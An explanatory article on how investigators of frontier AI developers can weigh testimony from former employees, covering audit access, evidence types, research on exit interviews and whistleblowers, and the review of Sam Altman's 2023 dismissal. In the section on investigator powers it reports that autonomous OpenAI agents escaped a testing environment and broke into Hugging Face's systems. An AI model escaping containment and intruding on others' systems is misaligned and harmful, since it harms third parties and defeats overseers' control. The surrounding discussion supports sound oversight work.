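# Former employees as sources in external audits of AI developers

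## What external audits of AI developers are, and why they turn to former staff

An external audit of an AI developer is an examination of the company's conduct or systems by people who do not work for it. The developers discussed here train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each has published a policy on how it tests its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Outsiders have difficulty checking whether a company keeps to its policy because nearly all the relevant records, systems and people are inside the company, which controls access to them. Former employees are the main exception, because they have seen inside the company and no longer need a manager's permission to talk, although contracts may still restrict what they can say.

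Financial audits follow professional standards, but people use the word "audit" loosely in AI. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a strict definition, in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing did not yet exist by this definition.

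Some people had also taken METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, for an auditor. METR said in 2024 that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, the OpenAI and Anthropic models it had tested. It described the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations. Confidentiality agreements covered all of the work, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody formally expected the findings to affect a release. The testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for a particular task) and never had the version that OpenAI deployed.

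Practice has changed since then. Brundage and colleagues count METR's later review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four "assurance levels", which rank audits by how little the auditor takes on trust. (Three of the paper's authors worked at METR.) An audit at the lowest level lasts a few weeks or months and relies heavily on the company's own statements. At the next level, auditors spend months interviewing staff in safety, security, policy and product teams, among other work, to compare how people make decisions with how the written policy says they should. Audits at these two levels can catch mistakes and neglect but are unlikely to catch deliberate deception. The two highest levels are meant to catch it, but Brundage and colleagues consider them not yet feasible.

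### Who investigates, and with what powers

Law firms, legislators, regulators, litigants, journalists and campaigning groups examine AI developers, as do evaluators such as METR. Their powers differ widely, and the strongest is the subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or appear as a witness. The table covers the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, except for its second row, which describes a British testing institute.

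| Investigator | Can compel | Can only request or receive |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators such as METR | Nothing | Models, documents and staff interviews, on terms the company agrees to |
| Government testing institutes in the UK and US | Nothing, while testing is voluntary | Models, before or after release |
| Law firms that a company's board hires | Files and cooperation from current staff, on the board's orders | Accounts from people who have left |
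| Legislative committees | Documents and sworn testimony, by subpoena | Voluntary testimony, replies to letters |
| Regulators and attorneys general | Whatever their statutes cover | Anything beyond the statute |
| Parties to a lawsuit, through the court | Documents and sworn testimony that bear on the case | Interviews outside the court process |
| Journalists | Nothing | Interviews, leaked or volunteered documents |
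| Watchdog groups | Nothing from the company | Public filings, volunteered accounts |

Evaluators depend on the developer's consent, which affects the terms they get. In July 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) recounts that the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers at OpenAI's offices for six days, with seven agreed questions. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Other evaluators get more generous terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team that October.

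Government testers can be in the same position as private ones. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation works through voluntary agreements with developers, according to the online magazine Tech Policy Press. Its British counterpart has no more leverage. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for testing there, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

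Laws can compel developers to disclose information, but only what the statute covers. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which the law ties to death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face breach began inside an evaluation, and Goyal and colleagues note that it triggered no mandatory report. A lawsuit can reach further. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 80 incidents that in his view showed a "loss of control" and on a culture that he says puts growth ahead of safety. To prove these allegations, the state can seek internal documents and question witnesses under oath, including former employees. A confidentiality agreement is generally no ground for refusing a subpoena.

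A law firm that works for a company's board gets its authority from the board. It may see more of the company's files than any evaluator, but the board usually decides how much of the result to publish. Journalists and watchdog groups have no such authority, but they can offer sources anonymity and an audience, which is enough to persuade some former employees to talk.

### Documents, logs, tests and testimony

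Whatever their powers, investigators work with four kinds of evidence. Documents include policies, board minutes, emails, release checklists and incident reports. Logs are records that computer systems generate as they run, such as the start time of a training run or the list of tests a model went through. Investigators also run their own tests, in which they give the model questions or tasks directly. Testimony is what people tell investigators.

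A company's documents can be in perfect order when its practices are not. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Equifax, the American credit bureau that suffered a large data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents, but left known vulnerabilities unpatched until attackers used them. Logs are harder to embellish and are good records of times and quantities, but they don't include the reasons for what happened.

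Tests are also limited because they examine the model, while many questions about safety practice concern the people around it. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how much of a model's internal workings each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. More queries and a larger auditor helped most in estimating whether a model treats two groups differently. Seeing the internals was decisive in catching a developer that passes off the model's response to some other input as its real answer. These results help an evaluator decide what to negotiate for, but all the tasks concern the model. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model itself.

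A log and a plan may show that a safety test ran for four days when the team had expected ten, but they don't show whether the team found a faster method or dropped half its work to meet a fixed launch date. Someone who was there can tell auditors which it was. They can also describe an objection that was raised in a meeting but left out of the minutes, or a concern that staff stopped raising because they expected no answer. If an objection was made by email, the email is enough evidence, but someone has to know to ask for it.

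*Frontier AI Auditing* describes commercial pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early as a structural conflict of interest. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies adhere to their own safety frameworks. To find out whether a company does, an auditor has to talk to people.

### How often auditors hear from former staff

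Judging by the published record, the people auditors talk to are almost always current employees. Nobody appears to have counted how many published AI audits drew on interviews with former staff, but indirect evidence points to very few. Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessments up to December 2025. Across the pilots where companies had allowed unusually deep access, the access the researchers knew of included some internal documents, models' written reasoning and only one staff interview. They knew of no explicit outside assessment of a leading developer's safety culture.

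The paper's proposals for the future are broader. Its table of 37 kinds of information that an auditor might use includes interviews with staff, executives and board members, as well as casual conversations with employees, but it still leaves out former staff. The table is not presented as complete, and the omission may simply be because most of its entries are things a company can grant access to, and a company cannot grant access to people it no longer employs.

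Later arrangements also rely on people the company currently employs. After the Hugging Face breach, METR called for independent investigations of serious incidents, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists interviewing staff among the powers METR thinks investigators need. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that took part in the inquiry at OpenAI, thanked OpenAI staff for making time for its questions. When OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, it promised them discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work.

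Formal AI audits rarely if ever report interviews with former staff. Journalists, legislators and watchdog groups have used such testimony the most. Journalists and watchdog groups turn to it because companies don't have to show them their logs.

### Current and former staff as sources

The main argument for consulting former employees is that they are freer to speak. A current employee who talks to an evaluator is discussing an employer with someone the employer invited, and the terms of access may limit how the evaluator can use the answers. Under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to the statement or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This keeps unconfirmed hearsay out of print, but it also means that an employee's uncorroborated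 account of a spoken objection can be published only if OpenAI agrees. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is looser. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may share information as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

Former employees can talk to anyone, within the limits of the agreements they signed. Most remain under a duty of confidentiality, and some have signed a non-disparagement agreement, in which they promise not to criticise the company.

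Current and former employees face different kinds of retaliation. A current employee can lose a job, a promotion or a place on a project. Someone who has left may still own shares in the company, need a reference from it or hope for work at one of its few competitors, and the company can sue them for breach of contract. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) finds that most existing whistleblower protections cover all employees within an organisation, and that extending them to contractors and third parties might improve accountability but would require further reporting channels and legal frameworks. Whether someone who has left counts as an employee depends on the statute. The same report cites "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a 2024 open letter whose signatories included current and former employees of AI companies.

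Current staff have better access to evidence than former staff because they can still open files and check dates. People who leave lose their accounts and laptops, and may break the law by keeping copies, so they have to rely on memory and perhaps some personal notes. Current staff also know how the company works today. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major model releases came about every 110 days. At that pace, a researcher who left a year ago has missed three releases, along with any changes to the testing rules. Such outdated knowledge matters a great deal if the investigator wants to know whether the company is safe now, but much less if they want to know what happened before a particular launch.

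### Four types of claim

Former staff also make different kinds of claims. Suppose a researcher who has left a developer talks to an investigator. She says that the safety signature on a certain model's release checklist is dated after the launch, and that when she asked for two more weeks of testing at a meeting in March, the head of product refused. She also says that the leadership cares more about growth than about safety, and that within five years the company will build a system it cannot control.

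The checklist she described is a record that the company could produce. Her memory of it matters only until someone obtains the checklist, and if investigators cannot compel the company to hand it over, they can at least ask for it by name. If a company withholds such a record without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

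The refusal in March is an *event witnessed*. It has a date and a place, and others who were in the room can confirm it, deny it or remember it differently. Investigators need former staff most for this type of claim, because the event may have left no record.

Her view of the leadership is a *judgement of culture or motive*. She formed it from many events, some that she saw and some that she probably heard about. A colleague with the same experience could honestly disagree, and no single document would settle the matter. An investigator can ask what she bases it on, and will often hear about several events she witnessed.

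The last statement is a *forecast*. She may have learned a lot in her old job about the company's plans and how its models behave, so her opinion may be better informed than most. But it is still about the future, and nothing in the company's files can confirm it today.

People seldom separate reports of events from judgements when they talk. "The tests were rushed" sounds like a report of an event but is partly a judgement. An investigator can ask how many days the plan allowed, how many the team got, who asked for more and what answer they received. Whether the time was sufficient is a separate question, and the people who ran the tests may disagree about it.

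## How far accounts from people who have left can be trusted

Once investigators know what kind of claim a former employee is making, they have to decide how much weight to give it. AI auditing has no settled rules for this, but government auditing does. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, publishes *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book. The current edition covers performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025. These audits assess how well an organisation runs a programme, rather than whether its financial accounts are accurate. The manual doesn't bind people who investigate AI companies, but most of them are also trying to compare what an organisation did with what it was supposed to do.

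### The Yellow Book on testimony

GAO's *Requirements* divides evidence into physical, documentary and testimonial. Auditors should assess whether testimony is objective, credible and reliable. Under this guidance, testimony is generally more reliable from people who can speak freely than from people who may feel intimidated. An unbiased person with direct knowledge is generally a better source than someone who is biased or has only partial knowledge. A knowledgeable, unbiased third party is generally a better source than the organisation's management or anyone else with a direct interest.

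Former employees of an AI company are often freer to speak than current ones. Whether they have direct knowledge depends on the claim. The researcher in the earlier example has direct knowledge that the head of product refused her request for two more weeks of testing, because she heard him refuse. She would not have it if a colleague had told her about the refusal. The comparison with third parties is harder to apply, because former employees are outside the company but may still own its shares or be in dispute with it. The head of product also has a direct interest, so an auditor who follows these rules has no reason to prefer his denial to her account merely because he still works there.

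GAO warns that the comparisons are not enough by themselves and leaves the decision to professional judgement, without requiring a second source for every statement. Auditors weigh testimony together with whatever supports or contradicts it, and they need more and better evidence when the risk of a wrong conclusion is greater. A large quantity of evidence doesn't make up for poor reliability, for example when ten former employees repeat a story they all heard from one colleague.

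If the evidence is still too weak, auditors should not base a finding on it. They can look for independent corroboration, change the scope of the audit so that they no longer need the evidence, or publish a more limited finding and describe the weakness. They can also report the weakness as a finding. For example, if an auditor has only one person's word that nobody approved a model's release, and the company cannot produce a record of approval, the auditor can report the lack of a record but can't conclude that nobody approved the release.

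### What people say on the way out

Research on exit interviews gives some support to GAO's preference for people who can speak freely. *Discussion Willingness in the Exit Interview* (Giacalone, 1988) summarises earlier work, including a 1971 study in which Hinrichs compared the reasons for leaving that managers had gathered in exit interviews with answers to a later questionnaire. The two sets of reasons did not correlate significantly.

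The best-known study of this kind is by Zarandona and Camuso (1985). According to later accounts, it compared the reasons people gave when they left with the reasons they gave an outsider about 18 months afterwards. According to Giacalone, Zarandona and Camuso explained that people who are leaving have little incentive to be honest. They may fear retribution, want to part on good terms or worry about how they will look to a new employer. Giacalone adds that they may describe the company too favourably to it in the hope of a good reference.

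An AI company may answer a former employee's criticism with its own records. Suppose a researcher said in her exit interview that she was leaving to spend more time with her family, and a year later tells a journalist that she left over safety. The company may offer the interview as proof that she has changed her story. She has, but people often hold back in exit interviews. Her later account may also be wrong, since she has had a year to reinterpret events and perhaps has a new job that affects how she sees them. The mismatch between the two accounts doesn't show which is right.

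Giacalone also ran an experiment in which he asked 99 workers to imagine that they had resigned. He assigned each of them positive or negative feelings towards the company and towards the personnel manager who would interview them. They then rated how much they would disclose about twelve topics, on a scale from 1 to 5. Feelings towards the interviewer made a significant difference on eight topics, while feelings towards the company did so on only one, the job itself. On the topic of senior management, the average rating was 3.74 among those assigned positive feelings towards the interviewer and 3.09 among those assigned negative feelings.

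The participants were playing a role, and they rated their willingness to talk, not the accuracy of what they would say. Still, the result suggests that who asks the questions can matter more than how the person feels about the company. A former employee of an AI developer may tell a trusted journalist things that she would not tell a law firm hired by the company's board. The two investigators could get different accounts from her even if she lied to neither. The journalist would probably hear more, but might be less inclined to challenge it.

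### Whether current staff know more

*Crowdsourced employer reviews and stock returns* (Green, Huang and colleagues, 2019) compared reviews by current and former employees directly. It used more than a million reviews written between 2008 and 2016 on Glassdoor, a website where people anonymously rate their employers from one to five stars. Each quarter, firms were ranked by the change in their average rating. Over the following quarter, shares in the fifth of firms whose ratings had improved most returned 0.74% a month more than shares in the fifth whose ratings had done worst, with larger firms given more weight.

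The study repeated the analysis separately for reviews by current and former staff. With firms weighted equally and standard risk factors controlled for, the gap was 0.88% a month for current employees' reviews and a statistically insignificant 0.28% for former employees'. But the 95% confidence interval for former employees' reviews runs from roughly −0.6% to 1.2%, which includes the figure for current employees'. The study detected useful information only in current employees' reviews, but this does not show that former employees' reviews contain none.

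Green and colleagues think current staff's reviews predict returns better than former staff's because current staff see how the business is doing before investors can. The relationship with returns also fades after one quarter, as one would expect if the reviews contained news that soon became public. The comparison therefore measures how recent people's commercial knowledge is, and has little bearing on whether they are honest or remember a meeting correctly. For an AI investigator, the result is mainly a reason to ask current staff about current practice.

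Other results are more useful for judging accounts of a company's culture. Across the whole sample of 3,906 firms, the most common rating for senior management was one star, the lowest possible, compared with three for every other category. A former employee of an AI developer who says she doesn't trust its leadership may have excellent reasons, but her opinion alone does little to distinguish that developer from thousands of other firms.

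Pooled opinions were more informative. Changes in the average rating of senior management predicted returns about as well as changes in the overall rating did. Averaging removes much of the noise from individual likes and dislikes, but it requires more opinions than AI investigators usually have. Even to compare current and former staff, Green and colleagues required at least ten reviews from the relevant group in each of two consecutive quarters. Reviews from a firm's first three years on the site also predicted returns better than later ones, perhaps because early reviewers had less consensus to follow. Former safety researchers from the same company often know each other and read each other's public statements, so their opinions may be less independent than one would expect from their number.

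Other research on employee reviews has produced mixed results. *What Do Employees Know?* (Huang, Li and Markov, 2019) found that employees' average view of their firm's outlook predicted bad news more strongly than good news, and that the amount and kind of information varied with people's jobs. Not every analysis of Glassdoor data supports Green and colleagues' findings about returns. *The Wisdom of Electronic Employee Crowds* (Gimpl, 2025) describes the research as fragmented between disciplines, and reviews as particularly valuable for studying satisfaction, culture and leadership. But share prices and earnings are a poor measure of safety, because a company could halve its safety tests and still report excellent quarterly results.

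### Whistleblowers in fraud cases

The outcomes of fraud investigations are closer to what an AI investigator cares about. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) studied American enforcement actions over misleading financial reports since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It identified which of them involved a whistleblower using 934 allegations that employees had filed with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which handles complaints from people who say their employer punished them for reporting financial misconduct. According to the trade magazine *CFO*, the sample contained 658 investigations, 22.5% of which involved a whistleblower.

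Cases with whistleblowers ended in heavier penalties. When someone went to prison, the average sentence was 41.9 months with a whistleblower and 22.5 months without. When a company paid a penalty, the predicted amount was more than $30 million with a whistleblower and $8.7 million without. The researchers advised caution about these amounts because a few enormous cases distort the averages. An earlier version of the work, *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015), used actions going back to 1978 and put the average increase in company penalties at about $77 million. The two results are not directly comparable because the samples and methods differ, but the size of the effect clearly depends a lot on how one estimates it, which is another reason for caution.

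Whether whistleblowers caused the heavier penalties is also uncertain. People may be more likely to come forward when the fraud is worse. The researchers controlled for the severity of the violation and many other factors, but they could not observe whether regulators had used what the whistleblowers told them.

The study also can't show how often whistleblowers are right, because it includes only cases in which regulators took action. It leaves out complaints that led nowhere, some of which were probably frivolous, though others were true. Call and colleagues cite the whistleblower Harry Markopolos, who says he gave the Securities and Exchange Commission everything he knew in 2000 about Bernard Madoff's fraud. He reported his concerns five times, and by his account nobody listened until it was far too late.

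The timing of the complaints is probably the most relevant detail for AI. According to ASU Now's *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017), 135 of the 148 whistleblowers in the sample complained after a regulator had begun to investigate. If they helped, it was mostly by adding to an existing inquiry, for example by explaining a document or suggesting whom to question. Former AI employees could do the same, but the benefit depends on whether the investigator can demand the evidence they point to. Much of what former AI staff complain about is also legal, so it may never lead to a penalty that researchers could count.

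### Biases against and in favour of the company

An investigator can't tell from these studies which way a particular person leans. The table lists the main pressures on people who have left an AI developer and some ways to detect those pressures. The first four tend to make an account harsher, and the last four make it milder or shorter.

| Pressure | Likely effect on the account | What an investigator can look for |
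|---|---|---|
| Grievance over a dismissal, a lost argument or a cancelled project | Events sound worse, and the other side's reasons disappear | Messages that the person wrote before the dispute |
| A new employer, especially a competitor | Ordinary faults sound peculiar to the old company | How the new employer handles the same problem |
| A public cause, such as a campaign for regulation | Ambiguous events become examples of what the campaign opposes | Whether the account includes facts that are awkward for the campaign |
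| Hindsight after an accident or scandal | A vague worry becomes a clear warning | Dated notes and emails from the time |
| Shares that the person still owns | Criticism becomes milder, or waits until the shares are sold | What the person owns and when they can sell it |
| Need for a reference or another job in the field | Names and details drop out | Whether the person says more when promised anonymity |
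| Friends who still work there | Blame moves from individuals to "the process" | Who took each decision |
| Fear of a lawsuit | Some subjects never come up | The wording of the exit agreement |

Most pressures in a company's favour keep former employees quiet, which is harder to detect than the distortion that pressures against it tend to produce. If an angry researcher exaggerates, the company can rebut her claim and an investigator can check it. But a colleague who keeps quiet because he owns shares or fears a lawsuit gives the investigator nothing to check, and his silence can be mistaken for satisfaction. Investigators can partly correct for this by asking everyone they interview whether there are subjects they cannot discuss. The answers will show where an account is incomplete, though not what happened.

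A former employee can have reasons both to criticise her old company and to protect it, for example if she has joined a competitor but still has most of her savings in the old company's shares. An investigator can't calculate which motive will be stronger, and it may differ from topic to topic. The former employee might freely criticise the old company's testing, since her new colleagues do the same work and will be interested, yet say nothing about a problem that could reduce the company's value.

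Hindsight can distort even honest people's accounts. For example, after a model escapes from its testing environment, an engineer who left the year before might say that he had warned about exactly this. His emails from the time might show only that he called the environment "a bit of a mess" and asked for another engineer to help maintain it. He isn't lying, since he was worried about the environment and the company had reason to look at it, but the company never received the specific warning he now remembers giving.

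### Old, partial and unrepresentative accounts

Other problems, such as knowledge going out of date, favour neither side. Investigators can deal with this by asking when the person last saw the practice and reporting that date with the claim. If the company replies that it has since fixed the problem, investigators have a new claim to check, though the reply may also confirm that the problem existed.

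Former employees saw only part of a large company. A member of the team that tests models for biological risks may know exactly how long her own tests took, but nothing about the security team's review or the legal advice that executives received. Huang and colleagues likewise found that employees' information varies with their jobs. The risk of error is greatest with claims that something never happened. A former employee may know directly that her own team did not run a test, but few employees know enough about every other team and any outside contractors to say that nobody ran it.

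Selection bias arises because those who leave differ from those who stay, and those who talk differ from those who leave quietly. Investigators add to it in choosing whom to contact, often by asking one former employee to suggest others. Suppose forty people leave a company's safety teams over two years, and six of them criticise it in public. The other thirty-four may disagree with the critics, may share their views but have signed agreements that keep them quiet, or may have left for better pay without giving the matter much thought. An investigator who has heard only from the six knows that at least 15% of those who left are critical, but not whether the figure is nearer 20% or 90%.

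How much this matters depends on the claim. If one of the six says that an executive overruled a safety team in March, her being unusual doesn't make the event less likely to have happened. If she says that the company has a culture of ignoring safety teams, the experience of the other thirty-four matters a great deal. GAO makes a similar distinction about samples. Statistical sampling generally gives auditors stronger evidence when they need a representative picture, but a targeted selection can work when they already know which risk they are looking into. For a question about culture, the investigator could therefore send the same questions to all forty and publish how many replied. To check the claim about the March decision, the investigator would only need to talk to the people who were there.

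### What a motive to speak proves

People can have selfish reasons for telling the truth, so a company doesn't refute an accusation by pointing out, often correctly, that the accuser has a motive. Most of the whistleblower allegations in Call and colleagues' study came from complaints that an employer had punished someone for speaking up, so grievances were common among these sources. Cases involving whistleblowers still ended in heavier penalties on average than cases without them. That doesn't prove the whistleblowers' individual claims, but it fits the view that people with a grievance can know true and damaging things about a company.

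The grievance may also result from what the person is reporting. A researcher who watched her company skip a test it had promised to run would have good reason to be angry, to join a competitor with a better reputation and to campaign for regulation. Discounting her account on these grounds would treat the likely consequences of a true claim as evidence against it.

A likelihood ratio makes the effect of a motive easier to see. It is the probability of hearing a claim if it is true divided by the probability of hearing it if it is false. In an invented example, a former employee with no grievance has a 30% chance of reporting a skipped test if the test was skipped and a 1% chance if it was not, so her report has a likelihood ratio of 30. Someone with a grievance may simply be twice as likely to report one in either case, which makes the figures 60% and 2%. The ratio is still 30, so the grievance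 does not change how far anyone should believe the report.

But a grievance can also make someone more likely to exaggerate or invent a claim. Suppose a person with a grievance would have a 60% chance of reporting a skipped test if it was skipped, and a 10% chance if it wasn't. The ratio then falls to 6. An investigator who had thought the claim as likely true as false would be about 86% confident after this report, compared with about 97% after the first. The second report is weaker evidence that the test was skipped, but it would be worthless only if the person were equally likely to make it whether or not it was true.

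A motive should therefore lower an investigator's confidence when it raises the chance of a false report more than the chance of a true one. The risk is greater when the person gains only if others believe the claim, as someone suing the company for damages would. It is also greater for judgements about culture or motives than for reports of events, because judgements leave more room for exaggeration and no record can directly contradict them. The order of events can help show whether a grievance prompted a claim. If the researcher complained about the skipped test in an email in April and the company dismissed her in June, the dismissal can't have prompted the complaint, but it might have if she first mentioned the test in July.

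A former employee's motives should sometimes raise confidence in her account. If she still holds many shares in the company, she stands to lose money when the public believes her criticism, so she has less reason to invent it. For the same reason, her praise for the company would count for less than praise from someone who had sold their shares.

A source's motive matters less as other evidence comes in. Once the company produces the release checklist from the earlier example, auditors can use it to check the researcher's claim about the late signature, whatever her reasons for making it. Her motive may still affect what she leaves out, such as an email from the week before in which the safety team had already approved the release.

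## The law firm's review of Sam Altman's removal from OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed him and the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. The directors said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this had hindered their work (Fortune, 2023), but they gave no examples. The four directors who made the decision were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its founders, and three people who did not work at the company, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and only D'Angelo of the four stayed on the board.

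Journalists had no official explanation, so they relied on anonymous sources. On 22 November, Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter who said that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal. Their letter reportedly warned of a possible breakthrough in a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). Reuters had not seen the letter. The Verge then cited another anonymous source, who said that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had nothing to do with the dismissal.

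Readers couldn't tell which report to believe, because neither outlet explained how its sources knew. A researcher who signed a letter and a director who never saw it could honestly disagree about whether it went to the board. Someone with access to the directors' email could have settled the question quickly.

### What OpenAI published

OpenAI soon gave a law firm that kind of access. In December OpenAI (2023) announced that a committee of two directors, Bret Taylor, the new chair of the board, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, had interviewed several firms. They chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale. Both directors had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back. They had played no part in dismissing him, which counts in favour of their independence, but a finding that he had deceived the old board would have called that settlement into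 question. Sutskever later testified that he had no reason to doubt either man's independence.

The committee hired WilmerHale on 8 December to review the events around the dismissal, and the firm finished three months later. According to OpenAI, the lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, the old board's advisers and other witnesses. Few outside investigators have had this much access to an AI company.

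According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between the old board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. The firm also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. It concluded that they had the authority to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

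The point about the pace of development fits what The Verge's source said about research progress, but it doesn't show whether anyone sent the board a letter about Q*.

Most of these findings are about the board's reasons and powers rather than what Altman did. WilmerHale concluded that the board's public statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales", meaning that the directors did dismiss Altman because they thought he had not been candid. Readers still don't learn whether he had misled the directors. The last finding doesn't mean that he had done nothing wrong, since a board may be free to dismiss someone without being obliged to. OpenAI could have listed the main allegations and marked each one as confirmed, refuted or unresolved, perhaps without naming any witnesses.

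Journalists interpreted the summary differently. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, led with the old board's failure to foresee the turmoil or hear Altman's side. Bloomberg Law went further than the summary in its headline, *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024), but reported more exactly in its first sentence that the review had cleared him of any wrongdoing that would have mandated his dismissal.

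OpenAI did not publish a full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted, and it is uncertain whether one exists. OODA Loop wrote that the lawyers had submitted a report, but OpenAI mentioned only briefings to the committee and a summary of findings in its announcement.

Companies have ordinary reasons for keeping such reviews private. Publication can forfeit legal privilege, which protects a client's communications with its lawyers, and witnesses may have spoken only because they expected confidentiality. But here the client released the conclusions and withheld the evidence for them. The same committee would also have decided whether to disclose any WilmerHale conclusions that embarrassed OpenAI.

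The review became an issue in court after Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, sued the company and its leaders in 2024, accusing them of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Before the trial, he asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to exclude evidence about the WilmerHale review, arguing in part that OpenAI had been selective in what it disclosed. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, allowed witnesses to say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers, but barred defence witnesses from saying that a prominent law firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. Gonzalez Rogers reasoned that OpenAI could not use the scope or nature of the review to strengthen its case without a "mini-trial on the investigation itself", and she saw no basis for admitting the press release. She did not criticise WilmerHale's work.

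### The former directors and their successors

Toner and McCauley published their account in *The Economist* on 26 May 2024, in an article mainly about why governments should regulate AI. Toner added details in a podcast that month. Taylor and Summers soon replied in *The Economist*. Both pairs were defending their own decisions, since Toner and McCauley had voted to dismiss Altman, while Taylor and Summers had endorsed his return.

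Toner said the directors learned about ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. Taylor and Summers replied that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model already available for more than eight months. That may explain why managers didn't think they needed to raise the launch with the board, but it doesn't contradict her. Toner knows first-hand what she was told as a director, and if she is wrong about the other directors, OpenAI could show it with a single email from before the launch.

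Toner said that Altman had on several occasions given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. Taylor and Summers replied that the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern required replacing Altman, and they quoted WilmerHale's finding about the board's reasons. Both statements could be true, because a board might dismiss a chief executive for misdescribing a safety process even if it thought the company's products were safe. To test Toner's claim, an investigator would need to know which process she meant and what Altman told the board about it.

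The two sides also disagreed about how Altman treated people. Toner and McCauley wrote that senior leaders had told the board of a "toxic culture of lying". Taylor and Summers wrote that in six months of almost daily contact they had found him forthcoming and collegial with his managers. They were describing their own experience, but only of the months after his return, when he had good reason to be careful with the board. Toner and McCauley were relaying what executives had told them about an earlier period.

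They also complained that OpenAI had given few specifics about the review and had not released a report to employees, the press or the public. Taylor and Summers replied that the review was thorough and that both women had contributed to it. Their reply addresses whether WilmerHale heard the former directors' side, but does not show outsiders how the firm assessed it.

Both women later testified in Musk's lawsuit. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that they were among several witnesses who said there had been concerns about Altman's truthfulness. Gonzalez Rogers allowed testimony about their *Economist* article because they had written it. She excluded the parts of McCauley's deposition (sworn testimony taken before trial) about a *Wall Street Journal* article on the dismissal, because no witness at the trial had written it.

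### Where Sutskever's memo came from

The lawsuit also revealed much of the evidence the board had relied on. MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025) reported that a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in July 2025 to hand over documents about the dismissal. On 1 October lawyers questioned Sutskever, who had left OpenAI in 2024. Someone later posted selected pages of his testimony online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

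Before the dismissal, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo about Altman for Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. He had already discussed his concerns with them, and they had asked him for supporting screenshots. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions about him "disappear".

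Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, who was also the source of many of the allegations. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through the memo and asked Sutskever how he knew each claim and whom he had asked about it.

| Allegation in the memo | Where Sutskever got it | Whom he did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman once ran, had pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati, describing a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive | Lightcap |
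| The payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | Brockman |
| Altman had lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought of a safety review | Murati, who also supplied the screenshots | Kwon |
| Altman had subtly retaliated after Murati gave him feedback | Screenshots from Murati | Diane Yoon, who had been present at meetings between them |

Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him to speak to the people named in the memo, and that he had fully believed Murati.

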